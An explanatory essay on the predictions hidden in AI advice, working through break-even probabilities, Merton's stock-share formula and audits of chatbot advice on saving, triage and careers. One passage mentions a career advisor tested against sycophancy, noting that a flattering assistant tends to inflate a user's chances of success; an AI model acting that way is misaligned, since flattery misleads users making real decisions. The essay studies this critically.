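# Should AI advisors disclose the predictions behind their recommendations?

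## How a recommendation contains a prediction

People ask AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, whether to see a doctor, take a job or sell their shares, and the reply is often a recommendation. Suppose someone with belly pain asks at eleven at night whether to go to hospital, and the assistant replies that it is fine to wait until morning. This is good advice if appendicitis, or anything else that turns dangerous overnight, is unlikely enough, but the reply leaves out how unlikely that is.

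An *implicit prediction* is an unstated probability or expected value that must hold for a recommendation to make sense. *Disclosure* means telling the user this prediction, in numbers or words, whether or not they ask. Whether AI assistants should disclose is a new question, but human advisers have long faced versions of it. Since the 1970s, physicians have had a formula for how likely a disease must be before treatment is worth its risks. Economists have tried for even longer to infer people's expectations from their choices. Both lines of work rest on expected utility.

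### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when you don't know what will happen. *Utility* is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding. To get the expected utility of an option, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The best option is the one with the highest total.

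The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry but carrying the umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, with the same order and the same chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

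The same arithmetic also lets you infer something about the chance of rain when a friend tells you only to take the umbrella. With the first set of utilities, the advice makes sense if the chance is above 50%. With the second set, it has to be above 67%.

The order of the outcomes is not enough, so the theory also needs a way to measure the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. You offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until the person has no preference. If the lottery then gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature,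 but the calculations below use only the relative distances, which are the same whatever zero and unit you choose.

The relevant probability of an outcome is its probability if the person chooses a given option, which makes it a *conditional forecast*. People who go to hospital at night are sicker on average than people who stay in bed, but going there does not make them sick, so comparing the two groups would give the wrong forecast for someone deciding whether to go. Philosophers disagree about how to define this "if" in unusual cases, but their definitions agree when, as in the examples below, the choice gives no information about the facts that the outcome depends on.

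### The break-even rule

Much everyday advice is about whether to act against a single condition that may be present. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this kind of choice into a rule for medical treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the short derivation.

Let *p* be the probability that the condition is present. If it is present, acting leaves the person better off by some amount *B* than not acting would. If it is absent, acting leaves the person worse off by some amount *C*. On average, then, acting gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *C*, and it is worth doing when

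*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, at which the two options are equally good. Advice to act implies that *p* is above it, and advice not to act implies that *p* is below it. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*. If acting helps as much in one case as it hurts in the other, the break-even probability is 50%. If acting helps nine times as much as it hurts, it is 10%.

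*B* is the difference between two outcomes, which is easy to confuse with the severity of the disease. For the person with the belly pain, *B* is how much better the outcome is with surgery tonight than with surgery tomorrow. For a terrible disease that nobody can treat, *B* is zero, so no probability of having it would justify treatment.

Five years later, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a third option, running a test before deciding. This creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician should do nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between, where the test is worth its cost and risk. So "get a blood test first" bounds the probability on both sides, and in that respect it can be more informative than "wait" or "go".

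### Health: waiting until morning

If, in the belly pain example, a needless night in the emergency department does 1 unit of harm and going tonight brings 50 units of benefit when the cause is appendicitis, the break-even probability of appendicitis is 1/51, or about 2%. Advice to "wait until morning" therefore implies that the chance of appendicitis is below about 2%.

Another user with the same symptoms lives two hours from the hospital and has small children asleep in the house. The burden of going is perhaps 5 for this user, which raises the break-even probability to 5/55, or about 9%. If the assistant tells both users to wait, it implies a chance below 2% for the first and below 9% for the second. This advice gives only an upper bound, so "wait" is consistent with a chance of 1.9% and with one of 0.01%, and a user might well want to know which it is.

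Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that applying the rule can lead an analyst to count the same event twice. Doctors often treat people to prevent an event that also defines the disease, as when a patient who has had a blood clot takes blood thinners to avoid another. The analyst may count the new clot once in the probability and again in the utilities. To avoid this, they treat the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of the event must be to justify treatment. The threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events that it prevents. If a hypothetical drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally, and 5% for one who minds a bleed twice as much.

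Human experts leave such thresholds unexplained too. Many guidelines class a five-year risk of a new clot as high if it is above 30% and low if it is 3% or less, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated those thresholds.

### Career: the start-up job

An engineer asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. The move will cost her 60,000 in lost pay, and her shares will be worth 600,000 if the firm succeeds and nothing if it fails. She therefore gains 540,000 (*B*) if it succeeds and loses 60,000 (*C*) if it fails, so the break-even probability is 60,000/600,000, or 10%. Advising her to take the job implies that the firm has a better than 10% chance of success.

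That holds for someone indifferent to risk, for whom every extra unit of money is worth the same. Most people value extra money less the more they have. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that, for this reason, a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper could not. In a common model, also Bernoulli's, utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Under this model, the engineer's break-even probability is about 21% if she would have 200,000 by staying in her job, and about 33% if she would have only 100,000. The unstated prediction in "take the job" is therefore more than three times as high for an engineer with modest savings as for one who is indifferent to risk, and the adviser may not have asked which she is.

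There is also an old objection to using averages here. One defence of maximising expected utility is that it works out well over many repetitions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists careers among the choices that people make too few times for that defence to apply. An assistant that gives the same advice to thousands of engineers does face something like the long run. But the gains and losses fall on different engineers, and start-ups tend to fail together in a bad year, so averaging is imperfect even for the assistant.

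### Money: the share in stocks

How much to invest in stocks is a question of amount, so an answer to it does more than put a probability on one side of a line. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, solved the problem for an investor who divides savings between a risky asset and a safe one. A simpler derivation is in Johns Hopkins University's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*. Write *s* for the share in stocks, *m* for the expected excess return (how much more stocks return than the safe asset, on average), *v* for the variance of stock returns, and *a* for risk aversion, a number for how much the investor dislikes uncertainty about wealth. To a good approximation, the investor does best by making this as large as possible:

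*sm* − *avs*²/2.

The gain on the left grows in proportion to the share, while the penalty for risk grows with its square. At some point a little more stock adds as much penalty as gain. That happens when *m* = *avs*, which gives Merton's formula:

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance).

We can now solve for the prediction behind the advice "keep 60% in stocks." Volatility, the usual measure of how much returns swing, is the square root of variance, so a volatility of 16% a year means a variance of 0.0256. With a risk aversion of 4, the implied excess return is 0.6 × 4 × 0.0256, or about 6.1% a year. With a risk aversion of 2, it is about 3.1%.

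| Risk aversion | Excess return implied by 60% in stocks, at 16% volatility | The same, at 20% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 14.4% |

Future volatility is itself unknown, so the advice really contains two predictions, and one of them can rise if the other does.

The formula also assumes that the investor has no wages and faces no risk except the stock market, which roughly describes a retired person with no worries about medical bills. Perfectly safe wages are easy to add, because they work like extra savings in the safe asset. If someone has 100,000 in savings and future wages worth 500,000 today, putting 60% of the savings in stocks puts only 10% of total wealth there. With a risk aversion of 4, the implied excess return then falls from 6.1% to about 1%. In Merton's solution the best share doesn't depend on age or wealth,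 so an adviser who tells people to hold fewer stocks as they get older must be relying on something outside the basic formula, such as their remaining future wages.

### One choice fits many predictions

The main difficulty with inferring predictions from advice is that different predictions can lead to the same advice, as the table shows. "60% in stocks" could come from an adviser who expects 6.1% and thinks the client is cautious, or from one who expects 3.1% and thinks the client is bolder, and you can't tell which from the advice alone. Yes-or-no advice has the same problem. "Wait until morning" fits a 1% chance of appendicitis if the benefit of going tonight with appendicitis is 50 times the loss from going without it, and it fits a 15% chance if the benefit is only 5 times the loss.

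Economists know this as an identification problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and keeps the rest only if the other player accepts. Many people offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski imagined six types of player, combining two sets of preferences (caring only about one's own payoff, or caring equally about both players') with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. Two of those four are purely selfish but expect low offers to be rejected, so an observer can't tell from the offer alone whether a player cares about fairness.

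A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can also lead to wrong conclusions about their preferences. In Manski's work on schooling, a researcher who wrongly assumes that young people consider their own ability when predicting the returns to education may conclude that they don't care about the returns at all. Manski proposed asking people for their probabilities instead of inferring their expectations from choices alone.

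The same ambiguity occurs in AI systems. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers a medical AI agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be too confident in its diagnosis, or it may be treating each question as a burden on the patient. A developer would need to fix different things in the two cases, but couldn't tell from the missing questions alone which case it was.

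A reader can infer a range for the prediction behind a recommendation only if they know the stakes. I don't think this is a fatal problem, because a rough estimate of the stakes is enough to infer an approximate range.

Even if we know only that a client's risk aversion is between 2 and 4, advice to put 60% in stocks implies an expected excess return between 3.1% and 6.1%. In Merton's model, an investor with any aversion to risk puts nothing in stocks when the expected excess return is zero, so advice to hold any stocks implies that they will beat the safe asset on average, however risk-averse the client is.

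### Separating belief from preference

A single choice is not enough to separate probability from utility, but many choices sometimes are. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proposed that a person considers one event more likely than another if they would rather bet on it for the same prize. Because the prize is the same, its utility does not affect the comparison. Savage proved that if someone's preferences over all such bets obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, provided that the value of a prize does not depend on which event occurs. This method requires a very long list of imaginary choices, some of which involve acts that make little sense, such as one that brings bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity.

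Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found an easier method in 1963. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains that they added lotteries with known odds, which can be used to measure a person's probabilities. For example, the engineer could choose between a prize if the start-up succeeds and a 10% chance of the same prize. If she picks the start-up, but switches to the lottery when its chance is raised to 15%, she puts the start-up's probability of success between 10% and 15%. This method doesn't require knowing how much she wants the prize.

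Both methods fail if the prize is worth more in one event than in the other, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a well-known case. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He believes that the chances are even, but he would enjoy money only half as much without her. A prize of 100 if she survives is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same prize if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He bets as if her chance of survival were two in three. His choices are consistent, so the observer cannot detect the error from them. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would never bet on her dying, and the observer would conclude that he thought her death impossible.

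Baccelli also gives an example about advice. You want to know who will win an election in a distant country, so you watch how a local expert bets. She expects a certain candidate to win, but she dreads it so much that no payoff would matter to her if he did. Her bets will therefore mislead you. Baccelli holds that any complete solution to this problem needs evidence about preferences beyond choices. The problem matters a good deal for medical advice, because economists who study insurance routinely assume that money is worth a different amount to people when they are ill.

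Researchers can give an AI model far more choices than any person would sit through, and can vary the stakes until its advice switches. This method belongs in the training and testing of models. But even if a set of probabilities fit the model's choices perfectly, a philosophical objection would remain. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that someone whose choices fit a set of probabilities may not have those probabilities in mind, because other, less orderly sets of beliefs can fit the same choices.

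That objection does not apply to implicit predictions as defined here, because the definition concerns what must be true for the advice to make sense, however the adviser arrived at it. "Anyone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance" contains a prediction even if the person repeating it has never thought about a probability. Whether a model's advice depends on a probability that the model can report is a separate empirical question.

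### Assumptions, confidence and disclaimers

Assistants often add assumptions about the user that look like disclosed predictions. With the advice to "keep 60% in stocks," an assistant might add, "This assumes that you won't need the money for ten years and can live with large losses." That assumption concerns the user's goals and tolerance for risk, which belong on the utility side of the calculation, and the user is usually the better judge of them. "Stocks will probably return about 6% a year more than safe bonds" is a prediction about the world, which the user may have no good way to check. Stating the assumption helps because it specifies some of the stakes, but the user still has to work out the prediction. Some statements are both, such as "You won't panic and sell in a crash."

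An assistant's confidence that its advice is correct is also different from the probability it predicts. It might be 95% sure that waiting until morning is the right advice while putting the chance of appendicitis at 1%. The two numbers need not sum to 100%, but a user who hears "I'm 95% sure you should wait" could easily take it to mean a 5% chance of appendicitis. One number can also change without the other. If the chance of appendicitis is very close to the break-even probability, an assistant can be quite certain of that chance and still have little idea which option is better.

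General disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor", "investments can lose value" and "consult a professional" don't disclose the prediction behind the advice. A simple test is whether the sentence would still fit if the advice were reversed. "I'm not a doctor" fits both "wait until morning" and "go to hospital now", so the user learns nothing from it about how likely appendicitis is. "Appendicitis is very unlikely with these symptoms, perhaps one chance in a hundred" fits "wait until morning", but with a break-even probability of 2% it would be a strange thing to say before "go to hospital now".

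## Predictions found in AI advice on money, health and careers

Many people now ask AI for advice on money and health. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 industry surveys in which about half of adults in the United States and Britain reported using language models for financial guidance. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In a study of Microsoft's Copilot, questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. There seems to be no comparable figure for career advice.

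Researchers audit this advice by asking a model many questions and looking for patterns in the answers. A pattern may come from a prediction about the world, a preference among outcomes, or a rule of thumb that the model applies with little regard to either. Advice based on a rule of thumb still implies a prediction, but the model may not have made a forecast that it could report.

### Money: a lifetime of following the advice

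Choukhmane and colleagues worked out what would happen to people who followed the advice of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, every year of their adult lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept the messages of 952 people, most of which were short. Only about a third of the descriptions gave a dollar amount.

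The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22. For each simulated year, they took the messages of a respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, replaced the numbers with the simulated person's own, and sent them to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random.

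On the whole, the advice would bring people closer to what economists recommend. Nearly everyone would own stocks, and nearly everyone would have more than $10,000 saved by age 30. The share of savings in stocks would average about 65% and decline after about age 45.

To find out what the advice implies, the researchers looked for the preferences that would lead a theoretical saver to build up the same wealth and hold the same share in stocks as someone following the advice. The best fit combined a typical risk aversion of 5.3 with a *discount factor* of 1.034, which is outside the usual range. The discount factor is the weight a person gives to utility a year from now relative to utility today. At 0.96, next year's utility counts for 4% less than this year's.

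With a yearly discount factor of 1.034, enjoyment a year from now counts for 3.4% more than the same enjoyment today, so enjoyment at 65 counts about 2.7 times as much as at 35. People with a factor below one also save for old age, because they will earn less then and because savings grow. It is hard to think of anyone who would prefer the later enjoyment even without those reasons and despite the risk of dying first, as a factor above one implies.

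Choukhmane and colleagues offer two other readings. The advice may allow for money that people want to leave to their heirs, though respondents rarely mentioned this. Or it may be paternalistic, setting a high target because people tend to save less than they are told to. On the second reading, what looks like an odd preference is actually a prediction about the user. An adviser who expects clients to save only two-thirds of any target might recommend 15% to get them to save 10%. A client who followed the advice exactly would then save too much and have no way of knowing it.

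The identification problem from the previous section also applies here. The researchers had to assume that the theoretical saver believes safe savings earn 2% a year after inflation, stocks earn 6.4% more than that, and wages and state pensions follow current rules and past US data. If the advice rests on different beliefs, the difference shows up in the estimate as a strange preference. For example, a saver of ordinary patience who expected a smaller pension would save more, and so would look unusually patient. The estimate of risk aversion has the same weakness.

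A further experiment does not settle the matter, because it changed several things at once. The researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a structured prompt containing the person's full finances, a 2% return on safe savings, the historical average return on stocks, and current tax and pension rules. The implied discount factor fell to 0.990. GPT-5.2's earlier advice may have relied on more pessimistic forecasts than those in the prompt. But the researchers also specified that the client was single and did not care about wealth after death, and they instructed the model to act as an adviser with academic training in life cycle planning. Any of these could have reduced the recommended saving. Researchers would have to change one line of the prompt at a time to separate their effects.

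The figure of 1.034 therefore shows that ordinary advice rests on something users can't see, but it doesn't show whether that something is a prediction or a preference. The figure was similar for two other models, at 1.054 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Money: round numbers and old habits

Other patterns in the same advice look like rules of thumb. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the recommended saving rates, and multiples of $5,000 made up 34% of the recommended amounts. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, while the theoretical saver almost never withdraws so little. The recommended withdrawals match the "4% rule", a withdrawal rate that a 1998 article popularised as sustainable.

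A rule of thumb can contain somebody else's prediction. "Withdraw 4% a year" makes sense only if investments earn enough for the money to last and the retiree doesn't prefer to spend more while healthy. Whoever worked out the rule had to think about returns, but a model can repeat it without doing so.

When stocks rise, they become a larger share of a portfolio, and under standard theory the investor should sell some to return to the target. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone, which also implies a prediction. The client in the previous section had 60% in stocks, a risk aversion of 4 and an implied excess return of 6.1%. If a good year raises the share to 65% and the adviser leaves it there, the implied return rises to 6.7%. GPT-5.2 probably just didn't account for rebalancing, rather than predicting higher returns each time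 the market rose.

The advice after a job loss is similar. When simulated income fell by about half, recommended spending fell by roughly the same percentage, even though most people had savings to draw on. Such a cut would be sensible if the income were never coming back, but the rule "spend what you earn" would also produce it. With the structured prompt, recommended spending fell less and recovered sooner.

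Some of the variation is random. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. For the client above, that corresponds to about 0.7 points of implied excess return. Anyone who infers a prediction from a single reply should allow for this much noise.

### Money: what the user writes and what the model adds

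Advice given in response to women's messages led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than advice given in response to men's, mainly because it put less of the women's savings in stocks. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the messages that did not reveal the writer's gender.

The recommended share in diversified stock funds that year was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labelled as women's than for men's messages labelled as men's. About two-thirds of the gap (0.96 points) came from what women wrote. They mentioned debt and safe deposits more often than men did, and investment strategies less often. The rest (0.54 points) came from the label alone.

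A stock fund earns the same return whoever owns it, so the label's effect must come from something about the user rather than a prediction about the market. The model may treat gender as a sign of how much risk a person likes, which is a preference, or of how secure their job is, which is a prediction. It may also be repeating stereotypes from its training data. Labels for race made almost no difference, though the researchers warn that subtler signs, such as names or dialect, might.

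### Money: one answer about risk

A client's stated risk tolerance predicts the portfolio an AI model chooses far better than the client's gender does. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to choose portfolios for 1,000 invented clients and measured which facts about the clients best predicted the choices. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. For GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models tested, the weight was spread more evenly across the facts.

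Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse". In effect, the models follow a rule of thumb that gives stocks to bold clients and bonds to cautious ones. Risk aversion should affect the advice, but so should future wages. A rule based mainly on stated caution will give similar advice to a client with forty years of work ahead and an equally cautious one who is about to retire.

Households' answers are unreliable. In a US survey that asked the same households the same question in 2007 and 2009, 41% changed their answer. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 of these households, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. The recommended share in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points where the answer had changed. Repeating an identical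 prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

The market is the same in both prompts, so this swing comes from how the model interprets the client's preference. Asking the client can correct a misreading. In a scripted test, changing the client's answer by one level moved the recommended share by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the share moved by only 1.9 points. The models still followed changes that the client confirmed.

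The same audit contains a clear case of advice based on a rule of thumb. Bakshi and colleagues described the same 100 clients at every level of willingness to take risk, from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any client, whatever their age or wealth. At 10, they recommended an average of 48% or more in stocks. In Merton's model, the first recommendation implies that stocks will not beat the safe asset and the second implies that they will, although the market is the same. The AI models probably take "unwilling to take risks" literally and don't weigh returns against risk at all.

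If the user says nothing about risk, the model has to assume a risk tolerance. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models answer a broker's questionnaire 100 times each as "an individual investor". GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored as moderate, with Llama the most cautious. The results are weak evidence about today's advice, because the models are several generations old and answering as an investor is not the same as advising one. But they show how two assistants with identical forecasts could give the same user different advice if their default risk preferences differ.

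These audits mostly vary the client's details and keep market conditions the same, so they reveal preferences and rules better than forecasts. None compares a model's stated forecast of stock returns with its recommendation. The closest evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in stocks when people mentioned inflation or a recession. Those changes could reflect a different forecast for the economy or an inference that the client was nervous.

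### Health: reading triage errors as thresholds

Triage means deciding how soon, and where, a person should get care. A chatbot can send people for care too late (*under-triage*) or too readily (*over-triage*). In terms of the break-even rule, either error may come from a wrong risk estimate or a wrong threshold.

The pattern of errors gives some indication of whether an AI advisor has a low threshold for recommending a visit or distinguishes poorly between serious and minor cases. Lowering the threshold reduces missed emergencies but increases needless visits, while poor distinction between cases increases both.

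*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases, with all the relevant facts in one message, and asked it to choose between routine care, care within a week, care within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate care. The chatbots recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 5.5% of emergencies. Of their 786 wrong answers across all cases, 763 recommended more urgent care than the patient needed.

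The chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in their cutoffs between levels of urgency. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. The researchers also fitted a simple correction to each chatbot, such as treating its "within 48 hours" as "within a week". When they applied the corrections to reworded messages about the same cases, accuracy rose and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. This kind of correction could not help a chatbot that ranked the cases in the wrong order.

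So the errors look like misplaced thresholds, but ranking alone can't distinguish a low threshold from an exaggerated prediction. A chatbot that doubled every risk would also rank the cases correctly and send too many people to hospital. To estimate the relative weight implied for the two errors, you also need the chatbot's stated probabilities. The chatbots' stated confidence didn't help, since it was high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. The correct answers are also somewhat uncertain, because pairs of clinicians agreed on only 63% of the ratings.

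In general medicine, thresholds also vary widely between models. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 messages from reconstructed patient cases. They sent each message once on its own and once with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. *Missed care* means the patient needed a professional but the reply did not recommend one. *Unnecessary care* means the reply recommended a professional when it should have suggested self-care or asked a question.

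| Model | Missed care, message alone | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, message alone | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47.3% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6.8% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 59.3% |
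| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |

For most of these models, the instruction reduced one error and increased the other, as a change of threshold would. The instruction contains no information about the patient, so it is no reason to change the prediction. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction from most, and only Gemini Flash Lite reduced both errors. The figures for individual models are rough, partly because a length limit may have cut off some replies before the recommendation.

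These differences change what a user should conclude from the same words. Suppose half of the people with some set of symptoms need professional care. Based on the rates for the message alone, the chance that a person needs care falls to about 16% if Gemini Flash Lite does not recommend it, but only to about 46% if Gemini Pro does not. A user who reads "you can look after this at home" cannot tell which figure applies.

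The most common mistake in this test was giving advice too early. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Asking a question is like ordering the test in Pauker and Kassirer's three-way rule, and it takes almost no effort, so skipping it makes sense only if no likely answer would change the advice. A model that immediately advises a patient whose whole message is "I feel dizzy" may be implicitly making that strong prediction, or it may equally have a habit of answering at once. Yamin and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their medical agent.

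Some errors look like poor prediction. *Large language models for late-life depression* compares three chatbots on cases of depression in older people. ChatGPT under-triaged 10.0% of cases and over-triaged 7.8%, while the Chinese chatbot Doubao under-triaged 22.2% and over-triaged 11.1%. A different threshold would not explain why Doubao did worse in both directions, although the difference in over-triage was small enough to be chance.

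### Health: the dispute over ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases in 16 versions each. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could safely have managed at home.

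The emergency figure is based on only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. In the asthma cases it noticed the warning signs but described the attack as not clearly life-threatening "right now". This suggests a missing prediction, because the advice to wait a day depends on how the attack will develop, while the explanation was about the patient's present state.

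Two variations in this study separate probability from the consequences of each choice unusually well. In some versions, family or friends played down the symptoms. This doesn't change the harm of waiting, so it should affect the advice only through the prediction. In borderline cases, it raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Other versions mentioned trouble with insurance, transport or work. These problems make going to hospital harder or more expensive and so raise the break-even probability, as for the parent two hours from the hospital in the previous section, but mentioning them had no detectable effect. The results are imprecise, but they fit a system that adjusts its estimate of the risk and gives little weight to the burden of getting care.

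*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the headline figure. The researchers gave the original cases to six other models, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the same four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, which demanded a letter from A to D. A language model then rewrote the cases as patients' messages, and a doctor checked the results. The six models under-triaged 50% of the time when they could reply freely to these messages, and 21% of the time when they had to answer with one letter.

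All of the free replies that counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no category for same-day care, so the graders put it with "within 24 to 48 hours". Much of the measured threshold therefore depended on the scale's cutoffs. In 60% of the free replies, the advice to go to hospital also depended on something the patient was to check or report. "Go now if you can't finish a sentence" partly discloses the prediction, because the user learns which fact would push the risk over the threshold, but not how high the risk already is.

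For comparison, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29% among purpose-built tools. The studies used different patients and definitions, so their results don't show whether these tools perform better or worse than the chatbots.

### Careers: a stretch, or a good fit?

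There is much less evidence on career advice. There appears to be no published audit comparable to Choukhmane and colleagues' work on money. The best available case is a single product, the AI advisor from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. On its *Personalised career advice* page, 80,000 Hours tells new visitors to start with the AI advisor and to apply for a human one if they want to go deeper.

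In *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) describe a career advisor they built on Anthropic's Claude Fable with added instructions and context. They have put a lot of work into making it assess honestly whether someone suits a role. One of their tests presents users who correctly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch for now, and checks that the advisor does not offer them empty encouragement.

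This test checks the predicted chance that the user will get the job or do it well. That prediction is useful to check because a sycophantic assistant will tend to inflate it. However, a model that discouraged everybody would also pass, so the test needs a counterpart in which users are wrongly pessimistic. The post gives no pass rates. It acknowledges that the advisor has written some poorly calibrated things and recommends discussing any conclusions with a friend or mentor.

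Honest encouragement can mislead if it leaves out the probability of success. Suppose an application takes 20 hours, and the user would spend 1,000 hours to get the job. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2%, so "you should apply" is good advice at 5%. But a user who takes it to mean "you'll probably get it" might turn down another offer, which makes sense only if the chance is much higher.

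The advisor's views on which problems to work on mix prediction with preference. It will help a user find a job in animal welfare if they want one, but when a user asks which cause to prioritise, it tends to raise AI safety. That suggestion makes sense only if the user cares more about the risks from AI than about the alternatives. It also relies on the predictions that those risks are large and that the user's work could reduce them.

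### Careers: the demand for an occupation

Nearly all career advice depends on a prediction of how long an occupation will last. Suppose an assistant advises a woman to retrain as an accountant. The course takes two years and costs 80,000, including lost pay, and she would then earn 20,000 a year more than in her present job. Ignoring interest, she needs four years of the higher pay to cover the cost, so the advice implies that the extra pay will last until at least six years from now.

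We can also put this as a probability. If the extra pay will either last for 20 years or disappear before she graduates, she will receive either 400,000 or nothing for her 80,000, so she breaks even if the pay has a 20% chance of lasting. The forecast is conditional, so it also has to cover the job she would be leaving. If AI is likely to take that job first, retraining makes sense at a lower probability.

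Human advisers disagree widely about when AI will outperform people at most tasks. Qureshi introduces a podcast episode in which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours discusses a range from a couple of years to a few decades and explains what each possibility means for career plans. Our student would lose everything she had spent if demand for accountants collapsed at the early end of that range, but would earn it back several times over if the collapse came at the late end. Because Todd states the forecast behind his advice, a listener who disagrees about the timing can adjust the plan.

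An AI assistant that says "accountancy is a stable career" has chosen a point in that range without saying so. It may be repeating what was true when people wrote its training data. According to 80,000 Hours' *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future* page, many "safe" careers are among those most exposed to automation. That is also a prediction, and it would reverse much traditional advice. No audit yet shows which of these views the main assistants rely on when they recommend an occupation. Researchers could find out fairly easily by asking the same career question with different assumptions about AI, and checking which answer matches the one given when no assumption is stated.

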